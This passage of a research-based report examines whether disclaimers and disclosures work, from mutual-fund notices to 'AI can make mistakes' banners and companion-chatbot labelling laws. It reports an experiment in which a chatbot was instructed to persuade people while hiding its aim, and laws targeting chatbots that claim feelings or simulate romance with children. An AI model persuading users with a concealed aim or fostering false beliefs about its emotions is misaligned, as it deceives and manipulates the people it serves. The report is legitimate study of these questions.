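| the fund has no legal duty to repeat its past returns | 6.56 |
| past performance is completely irrelevant | 4.29 |
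| fund performance is random | 4.16 |

People noticed the disclaimer, and they agreed with it whether or not it appeared in their advertisement. But they could accept it and still choose the fund with the best record. The SEC had required funds to contradict the belief that high returns were certain to continue, which hardly anyone held, but not the common belief that they were likely to continue.

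In a second experiment with 120 people, Johnson and colleagues tested a disclaimer stating that, according to scientific research, funds do no better than luck and their past performance is irrelevant. Only this version made people less likely to buy. Fewer people recognised it than recognised the SEC's disclaimer (60.5% against 80.5%), so its advantage came from its content, not from being easier to notice. Putting the disclaimer at the top of the advertisement didn't help. The evidence for the stronger wording is fairly weak by itself, because each version had only about 40 people and the result only just reached statistical significance, but it is consistent with the larger experiment by Mercer and colleagues.

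The stronger wording also slightly overstates the evidence. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which differences between funds persist, partly because some funds charge more than others. The version Mercer and colleagues tested, which says funds "generally" don't stay ahead, is more accurate. A regulator who chooses the wording that changes behaviour most could replace one false belief with another.

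A disclaimer can also make people more suspicious without changing their decisions. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes an experiment in which some press releases about a drinks company carried a 120-word caution against relying too much on its projections. Readers of the caution rated the information as less reliable (4.86 out of 7, compared with 5.36), but they lowered their estimates of the company's value by about as much as readers who didn't see it.

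Telling people what to look at instead seems to help. *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) reports three experiments with 1,600 people, who chose between a cheap and an expensive fund 60 times and were paid based on the results. Participants kept chasing recent returns even after dozens of rounds of feedback. The standard disclaimer did not help most of them, and it led people with low financial literacy to make worse choices. A disclaimer that explained the advantage of low fees reliably improved choices, especially among people with little financial knowledge or experience. Similarly, people in the warehouse-fire experiment gave up the false explanation more readily when they received another one.

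### A denial next to the claim

A disclaimer can fail even when it contradicts the misbelief it is meant to correct. In 1999 and 2000 the FTC took action against three cigarette companies because their advertisements implied that additive-free cigarettes were safer. Most of the advertisements made no explicit health claims, and some praised the taste instead. The companies agreed to add the sentence "No additives in our tobacco does NOT mean a safer cigarette."

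The disclaimer is about as clear as one can be, yet it had only a small effect in an experiment by Baig and colleagues that Taha describes. The words "additive-free" lowered people's estimates of harm much more than the disclaimer raised them. Taha explains this with the linguistic principle that listeners assume a speaker is telling them something relevant. If a company prints "additive-free" in large letters, buyers reasonably infer that it matters, and the disclaimer has to counter that inference every time they look at the packet.

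The FDA sent warning letters in 2015, and the maker of Natural American Spirit later agreed to remove "Additive Free" from its packets and advertisements. Taha thinks regulators should have claims removed more often when the advertised feature matters only to people who hold a false belief about it. If a disclaimer convinced everyone that the feature was irrelevant, companies would stop advertising it, so banning the claim would reach the same result more directly. This argument doesn't apply to features that also matter for legitimate reasons.

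Disclaimers on dietary supplements have a similar problem. When an American label claims that a supplement supports some function of the body, it must also state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to treat or prevent disease. Three researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital reviewed studies of this disclaimer. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, people either failed to notice it or said it did not change their view of the product. Even after reading the disclaimer, many still believed the FDA had evaluated the product. MM&M, a trade magazine for medical marketers, reports that many dismissed the disclaimer as legal protection for the company.

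Meanwhile, the claims on supplement labels do persuade people. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, randomly assigned 4,403 US adults to see different labels for fish oil and for a made-up supplement. Phrases such as "heart health" made people more likely to think the product prevented or treated heart conditions, even when the product didn't exist.

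The supplement disclaimer is also hard to interpret because it describes what a regulator has not done. Readers who don't know how the FDA treats supplements can't easily use that to judge whether the pills work. *Exploring motivations, information behavior, perceptions, and intentions among dietary supplement users* cites an experiment by Mason and colleagues in which the government's disclaimer did not affect how safe or effective people thought supplements were, but a direct warning lowered both ratings.

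### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest also leaves people to guess how much it biases the advice they get, as when a patient learns that a drug company pays their doctor. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally don't discount such advice enough, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to exaggerate, and they have a strategic reason to do so if they expect people to discount what they say.

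A client can therefore become more sceptical but less accurate. In an invented example, a jar holds $20 in coins and an adviser earns more when the client guesses high. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the client takes off $1 and guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28, and the client takes off $3 and guesses $25. The client's discount has tripled, but the error has grown from $3 to $5. Disclosure helps only if the client's discount grows by more than the adviser's exaggeration.

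Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, and some researchers think that feedback, sanctions and professional norms restrain advisers outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection seems fair, because doctors with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe in the drugs they recommend, so patients have no obvious lie to detect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

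### Restaurant grades

Defenders of disclosure often point to restaurant hygiene grades, which give customers a simple rating as they decide where to eat. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in 1998. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This became a central result in research on disclosure.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the apparent reduction in illness from hygiene grades disappeared with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, and illness fell sharply across southern California as the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which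 had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. Hospital admissions did fall in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but Jin and Leslie conceded that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California. The second comparison is more informative because those counties had been through the same outbreak. Restaurants in neighbouring counties might have improved too, which would hide a real benefit, but this is hard to check. A few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so even the improved methods could miss a large effect. The health benefit is therefore unproven, though nobody has shown that it is zero.

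There is better evidence that ratings affect where people choose to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp, a review website, posted San Francisco's hygiene scores on its restaurant pages, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% compared with restaurants with higher scores. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one, which suggests that some cleaned their kitchens.

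These figures don't show whether diners' beliefs became more accurate. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, note that little is known about what people learn from such ratings. Someone who avoids a restaurant with a low score may judge the risk accurately or greatly exaggerate it.

Simple grades also depend on how well inspectors assign them. The Transparency Policy Project credits grades with improving hygiene at franchised restaurants, but it also reports research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Customers learn little from an A if almost every restaurant gets one.

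### Companies and intermediaries

Disclosure can also work even when few people learn anything from it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed the research in *Disclosure* and concluded that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a significant effect on the companies and advisers who provide it. They add that this effect can be harmful, as when advisers exaggerate more.

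Whether a company improves probably depends on how much business it could lose. A restaurant that loses 12% of its potential customers has a strong reason to clean its kitchen. A software company that could lose at most 0.2% of its sales has almost no reason to rewrite its licence, unless a journalist or a consumer group reads it and tells the public.

Such intermediaries need different information than the public does. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed inspection records allow them to test how well a food safety system works and explain the results more persuasively. A letter grade is useful to a customer but hides the information a researcher would need to discover that inspectors have become too generous. A long technical document can therefore fail as a public notice and still be useful, if someone with the skill and motive to check it has access to it. A later section considers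 whether AI developers' model cards find such readers.

For notices aimed directly at the public, Loewenstein and colleagues recommend simple, standardised and vivid formats, and information that lets people compare themselves with others. The fund and supplement studies suggest that a simple format is not enough. The notice also has to contradict the belief people actually hold, and it works better if they can act on it without specialist knowledge. Customers can act on a hygiene alert simply by choosing another restaurant. The SEC's disclaimer meets neither condition, because investors already agree with it and it gives them no other way to choose a fund.

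"AI can make mistakes" has much the same weakness as the SEC's disclaimer. Most users could agree with it and still assume the answer in front of them is correct.

A company can also reduce a misbelief by improving its product until the belief is accurate. If diners wrongly assume that a restaurant's kitchen is clean, they become right once the owner cleans it, even if they never saw the hygiene grade. A survey of diners' beliefs alone would miss this improvement, so researchers who study disclosure also need to measure the product.

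## Does telling users that AI can make mistakes change their trust?

The notice under ChatGPT's chat box has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested this exact wording in an experiment with 603 US adults. Most read a one-sided article, generated with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw the notice. It did not significantly affect their trust in AI-generated information in general or their agreement with the article's claims.

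Each group contained only about 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The evidence of no effect on agreement with the article is fairly good, because the data were about six times as likely if the notice did nothing as if it had an effect. For trust, the ratio was only 1.6, which is close to inconclusive. Some of the claims, such as that lower taxes on high earners would benefit all of society, are contested opinions, so the experiment tested whether the notice made people harder to persuade, which is slightly different from whether it corrected their beliefs.

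A 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make things up lowered people's trust in AI but left their agreement with a misleading article about the same. In a second experiment, with 620 adults, a longer passage again lowered trust without significantly reducing agreement. A short correction saying that the article itself was misleading reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations. Only the passage and the correction together brought agreement down to roughly the level of people who had never read the misleading arguments. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had learned to distrust AI still didn't know enough economics to find the article's flaws.

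The standard notice also had little effect on better-informed readers. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice did not meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses after they received feedback attributed to ChatGPT. The students already gave this feedback little weight, so the warning may have had little trust to reduce. In the paper's own survey, 75% of healthcare students in Saudi Arabia acknowledged that AI can produce incorrect information, so most of them would have learned nothing new from the notice.

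### Fuller explanations of the risks

More detailed warnings can lower trust in chatbots. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 US adults' attitudes to using chatbots for health information. A baseline group of 116 saw only the generic notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards. Each risk card named a risk, explained it and showed a chatbot giving an unsuitable answer to a health question. Participants had to wait five seconds, then rate how important the information was and say whether they already knew it.

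The cards came in four versions. They described either general risks of AI or risks specific to health, with or without extra cards on how chatbots work, for example that they generate text from probabilities. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions about trust.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the generic notice and 2.73 after the cards. The table gives this difference and the others in standard deviations.

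| Comparison | Trust in chatbots | Confidence in deciding when to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the generic notice | −0.45 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Health-specific cards, compared with general ones | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Cards with mechanisms, compared with cards without | −0.21 (borderline) | −0.06 (not significant) |

An effect of −0.45 means about two-thirds of people who saw only the generic notice trusted chatbots more than the average person who saw the cards did. The cards lowered trust on every part of the scale, including beliefs about chatbots' competence and willingness to follow their advice. Explaining the mechanism had no clear extra effect. The main test narrowly missed statistical significance and a secondary test narrowly reached it, so a small effect is possible.

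The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis. They made no measurable difference for emotional companionship, the one task for which people preferred a chatbot to a web search. This makes sense because people who want company probably care less about factual errors.

But the cards did not make people more confident that they knew when to rely on AI. In written comments, many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. The cards did raise this confidence among people who did well on a two-question quiz about AI. They lowered trust the most among people who did badly on the quiz, who had trusted chatbots the most to begin with. These group differences came from exploratory analyses, and only the result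 for confidence would remain statistically significant after a standard adjustment for the number of tests.

### Whether the lower trust was more accurate

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a way to correct miscalibrated trust, but the study can't show that the cards improved calibration. No professional had checked the five health answers, so there was no correct level of trust to compare with 3.13 or 2.73. Participants rated statements on matters such as how comfortable they would feel acting on a chatbot's information. They did not estimate how often it was right or have to tell right answers from wrong ones. The cards may have improved their judgement or made them sceptical of every answer.

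The cards brought the trust of people who knew least about AI closer to that of people who knew most, which is the best argument that the cards improved calibration. But the argument holds only if the knowledgeable group's trust was itself well calibrated, and it may not have been, since someone can know how a language model generates text and still badly misjudge how often it is right about diabetes.

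The experiment also didn't measure the effect of the generic notice compared with no warning, because every group saw the notice or the cards. The fall of 0.40 points is the effect of the cards compared with the notice.

Some of the fall in trust may have come from the procedure. The card groups spent several minutes rating the importance of AI's failures just before the researchers asked how much they trusted it, while the baseline group did no rating. Adding a group that read equally long cards about something else would have helped to separate the effect of the warnings' content from that of the time spent on them. The researchers also measured trust only once, shortly after the cards, so it's unclear whether the effect lasts. Few companies would make their customers go through this procedure, and customers would probably click past it if they could.

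The examples on the cards also had side effects. One participant objected that the AI's answers were "substantially worse" than any they had received. Another thought a privacy example meant that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Warnings that use vivid examples of AI failures can therefore lower people's trust while giving them a new false belief.

### A disclaimer as a sign of honesty

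*The Transparency Trap*, published in August 2026, argues that a disclaimer can increase confidence in AI because it looks like honesty. Its 52 respondents, mostly young, male and highly educated, rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner, and half also contained persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Average trust across the 378 ratings was 3.94 out of 5. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

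The argument about honesty is based on written comments from some respondents. The paper does not report whether people trusted paragraphs with a disclaimer more than paragraphs without one, the comparison that would test this argument.

The nearly identical influence scores with and without a banner are also weak evidence that people had learned to ignore it. People who saw no disclaimer gave it a middling influence score, even though it can't have influenced them. Each average also comes from only about 40 ratings.

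Larger experiments give no reason to think that people usually take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, though some plausibly do. The ChatGPT notice did not significantly change trust in Spearing and colleagues' experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people found advice with a disclaimer less helpful than the same advice without one.

### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also separately measured how people responded to good and bad advice, which Zhou and colleagues did not. Its 400 US participants each answered two difficult questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether each person saw good or bad advice.

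One group received plain advice. A second saw a one-sentence reminder at the end of every answer to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw highlights on the words the model had been least certain of when it generated them. A fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as right if it is closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and as followed if the person moves more than halfway towards it. Discernment here is the share of right advice that people followed minus the share of wrong advice that they followed.

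| Task | Form of advice | Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) | Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law test | Plain | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| Law test | Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| Law test | Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| Law test | Final answer left out | 37% | 42% | 21 points |
| Jars | Plain | 61% | 20% | 19 points |
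| Jars | Disclaimer | 53% | 26% | 21 points |
| Jars | Uncertain words highlighted | 58% | 20% | 22 points |
| Jars | Final answer left out | 45% | 55% | 0 points |

On the law questions, the disclaimer made people less likely to follow wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. This is the most encouraging result for a simple disclaimer, but it's fragile. The researchers compared the rates of following right and wrong advice in a dozen ways, and only this improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The disclaimer didn't make people's final answers significantly more accurate, and on the jar questions it hardly changed how well they told right advice from wrong.

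The conditions were also unusually favourable. The disclaimer was new to participants and formed part of each answer, whereas a standing notice sits in the same place below the chat every day. Participants had already worked out their own answer, so they could compare it with the advice. The researchers warn that a static disclaimer may stop working as people get used to it.

Highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance more but seems to have made people warier of good advice too. On the law questions, it reduced the share of wrong advice people followed by 18 percentage points and the share of right advice by 14, although the second drop could be due to chance. If following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, then by these figures highlighting is worthwhile only when the model is wrong in more than 44% of its disagreements with the user (14 ÷ 32). The model was wrong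 about half the time in the experiment, but a good chatbot answering everyday questions would be wrong much less often.

There is less evidence about medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms. For each accurate answer, between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that it was accurate. The share who agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate ranged from 11% for advice about heartburn to 36% for advice about a headache with disturbed vision. People could therefore often recognise bad advice without help, but were much worse at it for some conditions than for others.

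In Denecke and Gabarron's study, disclaimers had no consistent relationship with people's plans to seek a second opinion. 89% said they would seek one after inaccurate advice to ignore heartburn, which carried a disclaimer, and about 88% said so after inaccurate advice about a rash, which had none. The advice itself may explain both figures. The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer because it did not vary accuracy and disclaimers independently or randomise the order of the answers.

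### Uncertainty about a particular answer

Signals attached to particular answers could help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than a standing notice does, but much depends on what the signals measure. The highlighting in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* showed the model's confidence in each word, not how likely each claim was to be true. A model might have low confidence in choosing between "about" and "roughly" while stating a well-established fact, or high confidence in a false date. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did.

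Expressing doubt in ordinary language may work better. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which this reduced over-reliance. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), participants looked for medical information with an AI search engine, and some incorrect answers came with expressions of uncertainty. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from several such studies that only some kinds of information about uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately.

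None of these experiments told people how often the chatbot was right on questions like theirs. Zhou and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably estimate how often a general-purpose chatbot causes harm, because people can ask it anything and its answers vary. That is a good objection to a single figure for all uses, but it is less convincing for a defined type of question. A developer could measure a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions about drug interactions and show the result to people who ask about them. This might improve calibration but would do little for discernment.

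### How often chatbots include disclaimers

Chatbots' answers to medical questions include disclaimers less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer, meaning a statement that the model was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice, fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

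The decline was less smooth than these two figures suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues also report that the disclaimer rate for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% looks like a mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, so the average across the four must be about 10%.

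Current models differ widely in how often they include disclaimers. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. They found that 11% of the answers contained a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The overall rate of 11% is higher than the 0.97% Sharma and colleagues found, but the two studies used different questions and models, so this doesn't show that disclaimers are becoming common again.

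Most answers did recommend seeing a professional, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count as a disclaimer. An AI judge found this advice in 85% of the answers that Flathers and colleagues collected, and in 95% when the question came from a patient or a relative. These figures may be somewhat too high, because human coders found such advice in only 74% of a sample in which the judge found it in 85%. Still, the answers have lost less caution than the disappearance of "I am not a doctor" suggests. Advice to see a professional is probably also more useful than that disclaimer, because people can act on it.

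Both studies sent questions to the models through developers' interfaces, so they missed any permanent notice in a company's app. A user might see "AI can make mistakes" under an answer that contains no disclaimer.

Readers also probably can't learn much about how risky an answer is from whether it contains a disclaimer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined the two models' answers about ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, cases with more disclaimers were about as likely to produce harmful answers as cases with fewer. Sharma and colleagues did find more disclaimers for images that showed serious disease, but an answer about a serious disease isn't necessarily unreliable.

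### Whether users notice

There is little direct evidence on how many people notice the standing notice in a chatbot app, and asking them afterwards whether they saw it is unreliable. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who had seen an AI label before a chat remembered it, but 29.5% of those who had not seen one also reported seeing it. Surveys about the standing notice could be even more misleading, because regular users can guess that it was there.

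Advertising labels inside chatbots offer a rough comparison. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 60 people used a chatbot that placed advertisements in its answers and disclosed that they were sponsored. Twenty-seven noticed the disclosure, another four clicked on it, and 29 did neither. The researchers modelled the disclosure on the labels in Google's search results, which most people have seen many times. The notice that AI can make mistakes is at least as familiar to regular chatbot users, and they have less reason to look at it because it is the same after every answer.

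## What do "this is AI" notices and labels change?

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, or that an AI made the article or picture they are seeing, rather than to warn them that AI makes mistakes. Both are settled facts, so one sentence can correct anyone who is wrong about them. The benefit depends on how many people are wrong and what else people infer from the notice.

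### What the laws require

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require companies to disclose clearly that the user is communicating with an AI. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Five of the twelve cover any bot that simulates human conversation, not only apps sold as companions.

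The table compares the rules in New York, California and the European Union (EU).

| Law | Start date | First notice | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Start of an interaction, at most once a day | At least every three hours |
| California, first law | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, and for all known minors | At least every three hours, for known minors only |
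| California, Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 for the notice rules | For all children | Periodically, for children, with no fixed interval |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Probably needed for AI companions |

New York's notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *§ 1702. Notifications*, 2025). A user who chats for two hours every evening will see it once a day and never get the reminder that appears after three hours. Companies that break the rule face penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Manatt, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

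California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), is narrower than the summary of the twelve laws suggests, because it requires no notice for adults who plainly know the chatbot is artificial. Its three-hour reminder for minors also tells them to take a break. In September 2026 the governor signed Adam's Law, which repeals that reminder. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). On a plain reading of the bill's text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), the old reminder lapses six months before its replacement begins. The replacement comes with a default limit of one hour per session for children, so few of them would have reached a three-hour reminder.

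In the EU, Article 50 also requires organisations to label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. AI companies must put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

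Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), one prominent notice will usually be enough for a chatbot, but periodic reminders are probably necessary where users may become attached or distressed. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count. The guidelines also warn of "banner blindness" if notices appear too often. The chatbot notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust, which is an ambitious aim for a sentence that only identifies the system as AI.

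### Most chatbot users already know

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A control group saw no label. A second group saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

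Between 98% and 99% of each group, including the control group, knew that they had talked to an AI, so there was almost nobody for the label to correct. Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with one. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. In the experiment on flattering chatbots, a similar label had no measurable effect on trust.

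Showing people the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points and made them feel about 5 points colder towards the chatbot. The disclosure gave these participants new information about what the chatbot was trying to do. But the study measured persuasion, not accuracy. The instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the influence people resisted may have come from true statements. The disclosure also works only if the company reports its instructions honestly, and its effect could weaken with repeated exposure.

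A "this is AI" notice is more useful where people are unsure who is on the other end. *RealityTest* (2026) drew on 50 Reddit discussions and a survey of 500 people, and found that this uncertainty recurred in customer service, scams, and role-play with companions. A notice could correct a customer who thinks a human agent is typing. It might also correct some of the few Americans in the Searchlight survey who thought that a human writes a chatbot's answers. It won't help with scams, because a fraudster who uses AI to impersonate a relative won't add one.

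*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that AI systems should say they are AI whenever a user asks directly. This tells people when they are unsure, without interrupting role-play for those who want it. Under the Commission's guidelines, chatbots should answer such questions truthfully as well as give an initial notice.

### Believing that a chatbot cares

A person can know that a chatbot is a machine and still believe that it feels something or cares about them. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), most users of Replika, a companion app, described emotional connections at least as strong as those they had with people, but they did not treat the chatbot as genuinely human. Some felt morally responsible for it whether or not they thought it had humanlike abilities. These users would have learned nothing new from the notice "You are not communicating with a human", which doesn't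 address whether the chatbot cares.

A notice could address that directly. One New York State Senate bill would have required companion apps to add that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) attributes this sentence to the new law, but the section in force doesn't contain it. The wording would also be harder to defend than the notice New York adopted, because people dispute whether an AI could have feelings but not whether it is human.

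Adam's Law avoids this problem by regulating the chatbot's own claims. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from telling children that they are sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human. They must also try to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. A child may still conclude that a friendly chatbot cares, even if it never claims to.

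Some experimental evidence supports concentrating on such claims. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch no video or one of three videos, each up to five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

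| Capacities | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physical, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised people's ratings, and a second experiment with 604 people nine months later found similar results. The machine video, which explained how the models generate text, did not lower the ratings compared with no video. The emotion ratings may have been too low to fall much, since the other groups averaged only 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. The cognitive ratings didn't fall either, though they had plenty of room to do so.

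Some of these ratings are neither right nor wrong, and a higher score for computation may be an improvement, since language models can do computations. The participants were also ordinary adults, not people in long relationships with chatbots, whose beliefs may be harder to change. Still, if a video explaining the mechanics doesn't make people attribute fewer mental capacities to AI, a one-line notice is unlikely to. An advertisement that presents a chatbot as a friend might well make people attribute more mental capacities to it.

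Beliefs about a model's mind and trust in its answers can also change independently. People who watched the companion video trusted the models' output less (4.31 out of 7) than those who watched the tool video (4.77), even though they credited the models with richer minds. In the second experiment, the machine video made people less likely to follow answers that contradicted themselves. Explaining how a chatbot works may therefore help people notice bad answers even if it doesn't change what they think the chatbot is.

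### Could reminders do harm?

In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that repeated reminders may be useless or harmful for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Their opinion paper reports no new experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument.

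Users in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion isn't human, and they form attachments anyway. Some confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip at school. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could encourage the dependence it is meant to prevent. Reminding isolated people that their one source of support is not a person may also make them feel more alone, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

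The first part is well supported, since the experiment on persuasion and the interviews with Replika users both suggest that adults rarely mistake a chatbot for a person. The evidence of distress is thinner. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant who had discussed a possible break-up with a chatbot felt sad to be talking to an AI, because it seemed to mean there was no one else to turn to. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), which analysed posts by users of the companion app Character.AI, also found that a chatbot's artificial nature could be painful. These accounts show that knowing a chatbot is an AI can hurt, but not that scheduled notices make it hurt more often.

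The parts of the argument are also in tension. If users already know they're talking to an AI, a reminder can increase confiding or sadness only by bringing that fact to mind, and a reminder that does so might also weaken an attachment. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, defended the state's rule on this ground, telling BTPM in *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that users know it's an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of growing attached.

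The cigarette trials make it more plausible that reminders could affect users who already know they are talking to an AI, since picture warnings probably worked partly by reminding smokers of what they already knew. However, smokers saw those warnings every time they reached for the pack, while New York's reminder comes after three hours, when a lonely user may be deep in a conversation. The reminder may also tell users that their closest friend isn't real, and text warnings on cigarette packs carried no comparable message.

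None of the experiments described here assigned some users of AI companions to receive reminders and others not to, then measured attachment, loneliness or time spent chatting. The persuasion experiment came closest by measuring warmth, but only after a single conversation about policy with a chatbot that participants had no reason to be attached to. It is therefore still unknown whether reminders help or harm companion users. The new state laws alone won't show which, because nearly all of them introduce other protections at the same time as the notices. A company could find out by randomly varying the timing and wording of its reminders, since New York's law doesn't prescribe exact wording or limit how often they can appear.

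Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want research on when to send or pause them. They think a reminder may do less harm during less emotional conversations. Timing reminders this way seems sensible, although a company would have to judge a user's state of mind and might be tempted to pause reminders for its most devoted customers. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial about California's first law, goes further and argues that a distressed teenager's safety late at night depends on how the chatbot responds, whatever notices it displays.

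### Labels on articles and pictures

People who open a chatbot know they will get AI text. In a news feed, people often can't tell who or what made a post, so they can learn something new from a label.

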